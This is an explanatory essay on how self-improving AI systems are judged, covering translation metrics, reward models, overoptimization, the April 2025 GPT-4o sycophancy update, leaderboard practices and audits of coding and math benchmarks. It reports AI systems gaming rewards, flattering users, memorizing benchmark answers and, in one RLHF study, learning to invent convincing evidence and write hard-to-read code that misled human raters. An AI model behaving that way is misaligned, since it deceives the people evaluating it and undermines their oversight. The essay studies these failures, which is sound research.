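# Can a Machine Objectively Judge Its Own Improvements? External Judges and the Limits of Self-Assessment in Learning Systems

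## What it means to judge an improvement

A self-improving system is a computer program that helps produce a better version of itself or of its own output. Most such programs today are built on a language model, a program that produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of further training on chosen examples that adapts the model to a particular task.

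Someone or something has to decide whether each new version is better. People still do most of this judging, either by rating outputs or by writing the tests that score them. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for handing more of it to the model: expert ratings are expensive and hard to scale, and once a model comes close to human level in a field, human feedback may no longer contain enough information to improve it further.

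In each round of a self-improvement loop, the system proposes a change to its parameters, the software around it or only a draft answer. A judge scores the change, and the loop keeps or discards it before starting the next round. A judge is anything that assigns a quality score or verdict, such as a person, a test suite, a proof checker or another model. The development signal is the score that decides which changes the loop keeps. An audit is a later assessment by a judge that played no part in choosing the changes. It uses held-out tasks, which nobody used to train the system or to select among its versions. The audit is needed because a loop that keeps whatever scores highest will also keep changes that raise the score without improving quality.

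### One translation program, three judges

Suppose a team has a program that translates English into German and proposes version 2. Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2019) built such a pair in *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation*. Version 1 learned from about 5.2 million pairs of matching English and German sentences. Version 2 learned from these pairs and from 226 million German news sentences that another program had translated into English.

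Such programs are usually scored automatically with BLEU, a formula that measures how many words and short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation. On sentences originally written in English, version 1 scored 33.7 and version 2 scored 32.3, so a loop that used BLEU as its development signal would discard version 2. But professional translators, who rated each sentence for correctness and completeness without knowing which version had produced it, rated version 2 higher. Their average rating, adjusted for each rater's habits, rose from −0.18 to −0.05, a statistically significant gain.

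Edunov and colleagues trace the disagreement to the references. Translators' prose tends to be simpler and more standardised than text originally written in the language, so the more fluent German of version 2 did not overlap with it any more than version 1 did. When the researchers tested sentences originally written in German, using human English translations as the input, BLEU rose from 31.3 to 38.9 with the same formula and the same two versions.

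In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 and five other models grade their own work. GPT-4 translated a sentence, listed the errors in its translation and wrote a revision, which replaced the old draft only if GPT-4 scored it higher. The scale ran from 0 for a perfect translation down to −25, with one point off for a minor error and five for a major one. One Yoruba sentence was about mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 first translated it as a sentence about four rats that had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and a human rater scored this draft −11. After two revisions the wording was smoother, but the rats were still developing diabetes. The human rater again gave the translation −11, while GPT-4 gave it 0.

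A single graduate student rated a sample of 50 sentences and found no measurable improvement after ten rounds, while the gap between GPT-4's scores and the human ones grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points. With only one rater, and with newer models having since replaced those tested, the figures are weak evidence about current systems. The mechanism is still easy to understand, since a program that misreads a sentence when translating it may misread it again when checking the translation.

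So word overlap can fall while readers see a gain, and a program's own score can reach the maximum while readers see none. This happens partly because "better" always means better by some criterion. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, includes in its definition of self-improvement an evaluator that defines "better". Human judges also have to choose a criterion. For *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (Tan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), professional translators assessed more than a million words of machine-translated literature. When the model GPT-5.2 revised its own translations, the translators' overall score rose by 5.6 points and their score for style and terminology rose by 6.5, but their score for accuracy fell by 1.2. A publisher of novels might well accept the revision, while a hospital translating dosage instructions would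 have good reason to keep the first draft.

### Three senses of "objective"

People who ask whether a machine can judge itself objectively may have any of three properties in mind, and a judge can have one without the others.

A verdict may be objective in the sense that it is repeatable, if the same judge, or another of the same kind, would reach it again. BLEU is perfectly repeatable, since any computer will get the same number from the same text, but this did not help version 2. Model judges (language models that grade or compare outputs) are less consistent. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes how the preferred translation can switch when two candidates change places. For Chinese, the measure of such reversals was 51.4 for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.6 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the problem shrinks with stronger models. Model judges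 can also agree with one another more than people do. In *M-GATE* (2026), three of them reached 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, compared with 0.69 for three professional annotators. That is an advantage, but judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes.

Accuracy is a separate matter, and testing it requires ground truth, the correct answer or true quality to check a verdict against. Arithmetic has correct answers, but for translation the nearest substitute is a panel of qualified readers, who differ among themselves. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) compared automatic scores with the judgments of bilingual raters on 3,344 pairs of translation systems at Microsoft. BLEU scored the raters' preferred system higher in 74.6 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. COMET, a scoring model trained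 on human ratings, did so in 83.4 per cent. For pairs where the raters' preference was statistically clear, the figures were 88.2 and 96.5 per cent. Newer model judges can do better. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash's ratings correlated with those of native speakers at 0.73 or more in all five languages tested, while the correlations for COMET and another automatic score were between 0.27 and 0.62.

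The third property is independence, which means that the judge's errors are unrelated to the errors of the system it judges. An accurate judge is not necessarily independent. Suppose a program translates 100 sentences and gets 10 wrong, and a judge gives the right verdict on 90 of the 100. If the judge's mistakes fall at random, it will catch about nine of the ten bad translations and wrongly reject about nine good ones. If its mistakes fall exactly where the program's do, it will approve all 100 translations and catch none of the bad ones, even though 90 of its verdicts are still right.

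A system that judges its own work may not be independent, because the same parameters produce both the work and the verdict. How much harm this does varies from model to model. *DiscoX* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 ranked its own translations first while human experts ranked them third, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no such bias. In *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored its own translations 0.3 points higher than one outside model did, a difference well within chance, and 2.4 points lower than another did. But a judge that does not favour its own work is not necessarily independent. The outside judges were also language models, and if all the models shared a misreading, comparing their scores would not reveal it.

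A judge can also lose its independence without grading its own work. Some translation systems generate many candidates and submit the one that an automatic score rates highest, so a ranking based on similar scores may favour them. For this reason, the organisers of a yearly translation contest announced that human evaluation would supersede their automatic ranking (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*). *MITRA-Swarm* (2026) measured the effect inside one translation system by using two model judges, one to steer the system and one only to report results. The steering judge's scores were higher in all 12 conditions, by 1.9 to 6.8 points. A gap that varies in this way distorts comparisons between conditions, whereas a constant gap would do little harm and could mean only that the steering judge was more lenient.

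### Where people enter an automatic loop

Automatic scoring still depends on human choices, but it moves them to places where they are harder to see. The Microsoft work shows most of these places.

People first chose the goal, good translation across many languages, and chose BLEU as the main automatic proxy for it. They picked the tasks, mostly from news articles and transcripts of parliamentary debates. A professional translator wrote each reference answer, and a second one checked it. People also set the pass mark, so that only a version that raised BLEU went on to human raters. After those ratings, people decided whether to release it.

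Kocmi and colleagues infer that using BLEU as a pass mark led Microsoft's developers to discard versions that readers would have preferred, since versions that failed never reached a reader. Among 161 pairs in which Microsoft compared one of its own versions with the next, BLEU agreed with the raters 99.4 per cent of the time. Among 246 pairs that set a Microsoft system against an outside competitor, where BLEU had not been used to choose the systems, agreement was 90.7 per cent and several other scores did better. Kocmi and colleagues call this evidence indirect and note that versions which pass a BLEU filter may simply be easy for any score to tell apart. Settling the question would require rating the rejected versions. More generally, auditing only the versions a loop kept cannot show which ones it wrongly discarded.

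Researchers disagree about how far people can withdraw. In the future that Yang and colleagues envisage, humans only start the system, which then gathers data, evaluates itself and improves without continuous supervision. Their definition still allows outside checkers, provided these run automatically. But nearly all of the 1,250 papers that Chen and colleagues examined concern loops in which a signal is automatic while people still audit the outcome and control deployment. Their closest example of a fully closed loop is a system that ran four rounds of further training on a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks with no person involved, though people had specified its objective and the range of changes it could make. The choice of objective matters most, because a score for progress towards a goal does not measure whether the goal is still the right one. A loop with an excellent judge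 may therefore go on improving at something no longer worth doing.

### Which judges can certify what

For a given goal, some automatic judges deserve more trust than others. Chen and colleagues rank them in four levels, from the most reliable at the top to the most widely usable at the bottom.

A proof checker is a program that verifies each step of a formal proof against fixed rules of logic. It is sound by construction, meaning that if it accepts a proof, the theorem follows. It will therefore never accept a false proof, however long an improvement loop runs against it. The guarantee covers only the theorem as written, and a person may have written down the wrong one. Most work can't be checked this way because nobody can state in formal logic what makes it good, such as what makes a translation of a novel faithful.

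Execution and tests come below it. One runs the program and observes the result. The rules of a game work in much the same way, since they settle who won. A passed test shows only that the program behaved correctly on the cases somebody thought to include. Benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule) can also contain errors, and Chen and colleagues add that systems eventually learn to game any benchmark that stays the same.

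The next level consists of learned judges, including model judges and reward models, which learn from human comparisons to predict which output people would prefer. Learned judges can score essays, dialogue and translations, for which no test suite exists, and a high score from a good one shows that an output resembles what its human raters liked. But a learned judge cannot reliably assess work beyond its own competence, and a loop that optimises against it will exploit its mistakes.

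The model's own confidence ranks lowest, whether measured by the probability it assigns to its answer or by how often it repeats that answer when asked again. Confidence can be measured for every task with almost no effort, but it shows only that the output is typical of the model. Even that depends on how the output is scored. Tan and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 revise its own translations sentence by sentence. After four rounds, the model assigned the revised text a higher probability when it was scored only as writing in the target language, but a lower one when it was scored as a translation of the source.

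The order reflects independence more than repeatability. A model's confidence can be as repeatable as a proof check, but it is computed from the same parameters that are being judged, while a proof checker shares no parameters with the system that wrote the proof.

Chen and colleagues also report that self-improvement has been strongest where the judge ranks high in this order. They call this "a qualitative pattern we observe throughout the corpus, not a measured law", and the caution is warranted because one person classified the papers, most of the papers were only months old, and leading companies' unpublished methods are missing. The pattern is also hard to read as cause and effect. Proof checkers and test suites exist mainly for mathematics and code, so some of the difference in results between levels may come from the kinds of task. A judge's level also does not determine how accurate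 it will be on a given job. In the Microsoft comparison, COMET, a learned judge from the third level, matched the judgments of bilingual readers more often than BLEU, which on a fixed test set looks like a benchmark from the second level.

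## Human preferences as the judge

COMET learned from human ratings to score translations, and most chatbots learn from human judgments in a similar way. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, but a person shown two answers can usually say which is better. Developers collect many such choices, train a reward model to predict them, and use its score as the development signal. People still set the standard, but they judge only a small sample of the outputs, and the reward model scores the rest.

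### From comparisons to a training signal

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the method to modern neural networks, using simulated robots and Atari games. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which a program becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the one that better fitted a short description of the task, taking three to five seconds per pair. For behaviours that had no ready-made score, the researchers compared the clips themselves. They taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, made in under an hour.

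*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned the model on them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, so each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairwise comparisons.

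The reward model gives each answer a number, r. The Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons, turns two such numbers into a predicted choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or a 73 per cent chance that a person prefers A. A difference of 2 gives 88 per cent, and equal scores give 50 per cent. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the result, because the formula uses only the difference between them.

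Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. When A's score is 1 higher than B's, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so surprising choices shift the scores more. If 73 out of 100 raters prefer A, the total loss is lowest when the difference is almost exactly 1.

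A reward score reflects how reliably people prefer an answer, not how much better the answer is. If nearly everyone slightly prefers answer A to answer B for its tidier layout, the fitted difference between their scores will be large. If B contains a dangerous error that most raters overlook, the difference may be close to zero.

In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model learned from answers that resembled the original fine-tuned model's, and its predictions become less reliable for unfamiliar text. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from each score to stop the language model drifting too far from its starting point. To calculate the penalty, they divide the answer's probability under the current model by its probability under the original, take the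 natural logarithm, and multiply by a constant, β. An answer that has become ten times as likely has 2.3β subtracted from its score. The average of this logarithm over the current model's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

The method worked very well by the contractors' own standard. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons, and they even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

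### How often raters agree

The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another on 72.6 per cent of comparisons, against 50 per cent expected by chance. A separate group, who had contributed no training data and had not taken the screening test, agreed on 77.3 per cent. The reward models predicted individual contractors' choices about as well, matching 72.4 per cent for contractors whose data they were trained on and 69.6 per cent for those whose data they had not seen, so they had learned more than the preferences of particular contractors.

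This kind of agreement measures repeatability, and estimating accuracy from it requires a further assumption. If every comparison had a right answer and each rater found it independently at the same rate, 72.6 per cent agreement would mean that each rater was right about 84 per cent of the time. Raters' choices also depend on their instructions. OpenAI asked its contractors to put helpfulness first when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

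Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that a rater chooses at random 10 per cent of the time. Random mistakes cancel out as comparisons accumulate, but when most raters err in the same direction, the reward model learns the error as a preference.

### Overoptimization

Christiano and colleagues saw a program exploit its reward model's mistakes in Pong. When they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it kept the same rally going endlessly. Collecting new comparisons throughout training prevented this, because raters could mark down the odd behaviour as it appeared.

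To measure the effect precisely, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed far more judgments than they could buy from people. They replaced the human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and defined its score as true quality. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs. They then optimized a language model against each smaller model and tracked the gold score.

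They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the small reward model's own score went on rising. With d as the square root of the KL from the original model, these curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

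reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly optimization improves true quality at first, and β, which is unrelated to the penalty constant above, describes how quickly the reward model's flaws erode that gain. True quality peaks where the slope is zero, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n peak would be at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the highest-scoring of about 1,400 answers. Increasing n further would make the chosen answer worse on average, even as its score kept improving.

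Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so more optimization was possible before quality fell. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance, and going over the same comparisons four times did not help. The KL penalty worked much like stopping the training early. It held the model back from the decline but did not raise the quality attainable at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

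The riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" shows what a fall in quality looked like in the experiment, though single questions follow the curves only loosely. With ten candidates, the small reward model picked "A sponge". With 100 it picked a remark about tornadoes, which raised its own score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000 it picked a wrong answer about potholes, but the gold model, which defined true quality in the experiment, scored this answer at 0.55, higher than the obvious solution, a sponge.

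Later work has found similar limits in training methods that skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods when GPT-4's verdicts are used as the measure of true quality. Correcting for the known tendency to reward longer answers did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

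Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how many comparisons a given amount of optimization needs. In their mathematical model, the best attainable gain in true quality grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL. Doubling the comparisons raises log M by about 0.7, so it supports only about 0.7 more units of KL. For best-of-n, this means that twice as many comparisons support choosing among roughly twice as many answers, and going further risks overoptimization.

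They tested the part of the formula that concerns M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the predicted curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak quality, while a straight line explained 57 per cent. A plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent, so the steeply diminishing returns are more certain than the exact shape of the curve. The pattern held when random noise changed a third of the labels. This is discouraging for a self-improvement loop, because each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the number of human judgments by a larger factor than the last.

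In all these experiments, a model stood in for the human raters. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out another source of error, the gap between what raters choose and what they actually want. They cite an early example in which a robotic hand trained with human feedback learned to look as though it was grasping a ball.

### Raters who approve wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this gap with human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method described above. The researchers chose two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. Raters could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model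 wrote a program to solve a problem, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program and write tests for it. The 35 raters for the reading task were experienced readers, and the ten for the programming task were students who knew the programming language. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts.

The raters judged answers from each model before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which was which. For the reading task, the researchers trained one version with a reward model built from judgments of similar arguments and another with a reward model built from public votes on chatbot answers. They had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for programming. Because they had noticed that raters mostly tried a few simple tests, they instead rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available.

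Approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points for the two reading versions and by 14.3 points for programming, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The table shows the proportion of wrong answers that raters accepted, counting only questions the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|
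| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, public votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The raters were still careful. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the later answers and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained reading models had learned to invent convincing evidence and keep their arguments consistent, while the earlier versions often contradicted themselves. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so raters relied on their own tests, and its faulty programs could pass all of them. The reward was at fault, because when Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

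The size of the effect may not carry over to other settings. The models had about 7 billion parameters and are now old, the time limits were tight, and on the reading task the raters were poor judges from the start. Choosing between two options, they were wrong 42.9 per cent of the time before the model was trained with the first reward model and 58.5 per cent afterwards, which is worse than chance. More time or expertise might shrink the effect, but Wen and colleagues varied neither. The experiment does establish that standard training can raise human approval without raising quality, and that a developer who audited the result with similar raters would record an improvement.

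### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. In a May 2025 post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained how the update had passed its checks.

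The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good. In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

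The A/B test was a poor audit because it shared a weakness with one of the training signals. Both recorded whether people liked an answer at the time, so a model that had learned to please would do well on both. OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy to its release evaluations and let volunteers try some updates early. This is the company's own account, and it published no figures for outsiders to check how much each change had contributed.

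### Public voting

Developers also use human preferences to compare finished models. On Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes, estimating one strength for each model instead of one score for each answer. A model therefore gains more by beating a strong opponent than a weak one, and the site can rank two models that voters have never compared directly. On the site's scale, a lead of 100 points means voters should prefer the higher-ranked model about 64 per cent of the time.

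Voters bring their own questions, so developers cannot simply memorise the answers, but developers can still choose which results the public sees. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about 2 million votes on 243 models and found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 private versions there in the run-up to releasing Llama 4.

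Choosing the best of several noisy scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. That gap is within the margin of error, so a company that may discard the lower score can publish one raised by chance. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Some of that gap may be a real difference in quality, and picking the better version is ordinary product development, but it skews the comparison with rivals who had only one attempt. The size of the advantage is unclear, because the paper gives the simulated gain as about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another.

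Private testing also gives companies more prompts and votes from users. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the prompts and votes on the site, while 41 fully open-source models together had received 8.9 per cent. To test whether this data helps, they fine-tuned a model on different mixtures. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70 per cent increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. The researchers recommend that the site publish every score and cap the number of private versions. They disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site and had complained that these appeared too rarely.

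In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena (now called Arena) thanked the researchers and said it was planning improvements, but disputed several points. It said that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience, and that the largest laboratories often have several of the best. It rejected the training result as unrepresentative because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of questions and a model as judge, with no live votes. This objection is fair regarding the size of the gain, but it does not answer the complaint about unpublished scores.

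Even if results were reported honestly, it would still be unclear what the votes measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such leaderboards track how persuasive answers are to typical users on typical questions, not how well a model performs in long and consequential tasks. It relies on findings by Singh and colleagues, which concern unequal access and selective reporting and provide little evidence about persuasion. The reading experiment by Wen and colleagues supports the argument more directly, because one of its reward models learned from Chatbot Arena votes, and training a language model against it made answers more convincing but hardly more accurate.

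### Helping the raters

The main response to rater error is to have another model help the raters. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries, and people who saw the critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws. The researchers also found signs that even large models could detect problems that their critiques did not mention.

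McAleese and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. For naturally occurring errors in a model's code, raters preferred the critic model's critiques to those of human reviewers in 63 per cent of cases, and the critic caught more bugs than paid reviewers did. It also reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a rater to reject good work. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and raised fewer false alarms, so in this case the humans mainly filtered out the critic's mistakes.

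Debate gives the rater two opposing advisers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to a question about a text that the judge could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they had no help. Much of that gain could come from hearing about the text. Michael and colleagues (2023) ran a stricter comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, with people as the debaters. Judges who heard a debate were right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for those who heard a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. Adding the opposing argument therefore raised accuracy by about ten percentage points.

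These gains come from tasks with a checkable answer or a flaw someone can point to, and debate helps only if the judge can recognise the better argument. Wen and colleagues add that most of the methods they reviewed had not been tested on subtle, misleading errors, though the critiques of summaries were an exception. Reinforcement learning on human approval produced such errors in their own experiment, and they call for testing assisted judging against them.

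## Benchmarks as the judge: what audits of the tests have found

A wrong answer can still persuade a human rater. Benchmarks reduce that risk by applying the same standard, fixed in advance, to every model. But test writers also make mistakes, and audits published in 2026 found faults in a large share of the tasks examined in three leading benchmarks.

A benchmark has tasks, a scoring rule, a harness (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) and a budget of time or computing. One example is FrontierMath, a set of problems that expert mathematicians wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a typical problem takes a specialist several hours. The harness lets the model reason at length and run Python code. The model then submits a short program that returns its answer, and earns one point if the answer is correct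 and none otherwise. The model's budget is a million tokens, counting both what it reads and writes, and once it has used 660,000 it must submit an answer in its next message. Changing the tools or the budget can change the score even if the model stays the same.

### How SWE-bench marks a code change

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from real code changes in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report or feature request, along with the code from before programmers resolved it, and must write a change that solves the problem. The benchmark software applies the change and runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved. The second set already passes and should still pass afterward, to check that the change broke nothing else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

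OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes a task about pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's parts. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable should hold. The hidden tests begin by importing get_annotation, a function that the programmer who made the original repair had created but the user never mentioned. If a model makes the diagrams show type hints, as the user asked, but puts the logic in a function with another name, the import fails and the harness marks a working repair as wrong.

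### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had already tried to remove such tasks in 2024. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Developers came to report scores on it routinely when announcing new models. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from flaws in the test.

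OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the problems, or about 82. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required particular implementation details, such as the function name in the pyreverse task. In another 18.8 per cent, they checked for behaviour that the description did not specify. One task, for instance, was to repair a mathematical function that missed one solution of an equation. The tests came from a set of changes that had fixed three separate problems, so models often repaired the one described but failed the tests for the other two.

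OpenAI looked where it expected faults, so the figure of 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 problems make up about 16 per cent of the full 500. If nobody could pass them, a perfect programmer would score about 84 per cent, and the best model was already within three points of that. Choosing problems that o3 failed also made it hard to find tests that accept broken code, because such tests make a task easier.

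GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so these 31 add 6.2 percentage points to the model's score, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months. The hidden tests for one task required an option called edit_only in the web framework Django, although the task description did not explicitly ask for it. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the option's name and a correct guess at which version of Django had introduced it.

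OpenAI attributes this to contamination, meaning that a model's training data included a benchmark's tasks, their answers or information that gives the answers away. To look for more contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, trying different ways to draw out memorized material. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix from little more than the task's ID. All three models could reproduce the fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks.

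OpenAI did not report how many tasks this affected or how many points memorization had added, so the audit shows that contamination exists but not how much it inflates scores. It also explains how the benchmark's two weaknesses reinforce each other. When a test rejects most correct solutions, a model that has memorized the accepted one has an advantage over one that works out its own. A self-improvement loop that used such a test as its development signal could therefore keep a version because it had memorized old repairs better.

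### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks from the data company Scale AI. OpenAI had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. Five months later, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation because it had found that many of the tasks were faulty. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates OpenAI's post about the withdrawal to 8 July 2026.

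OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automatic filter analysed the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Two reviews of the flagged tasks followed. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the surrounding code, then a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark was broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

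This time the audit also found tests that were too lenient, meaning they can accept an incomplete repair. Engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, while the agents' review did so in 4.1 per cent. That difference is a reason to be cautious about using models to check tests, although OpenAI also says they make faults much cheaper to find.

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If broken tasks were always impossible to pass, no model could have scored much more than 70 per cent, so models must have passed some of them. Weak tests explain only part of this. Roughly a quarter of the benchmark's tasks were broken mainly for other reasons, and a model that scored 80.3 per cent must have passed some of those too. It could have inferred what the tests required from the style of the project, or reproduced the original repair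 from memory. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount therefore cannot correct the score, and it is unclear how much of the 57-point rise came from better programming.

### Errors in FrontierMath

A mathematics benchmark can also contain many errors, even though a well-posed problem has a definite answer. Before its audit, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2 per cent of FrontierMath problems and assumed 10 per cent to be conservative. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had checked the problems thoroughly, the version released on 12 June corrected 135 and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the original 350.

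In Tier 4, the hardest group, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. If all 19 had been impossible to answer correctly, a flawless mathematician would have scored 62 per cent. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose across the board on the corrected version while the models' ranking stayed broadly the same. The errors had therefore distorted the models' apparent ability more than their ranking. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which Epoch discloses as a conflict of interest.

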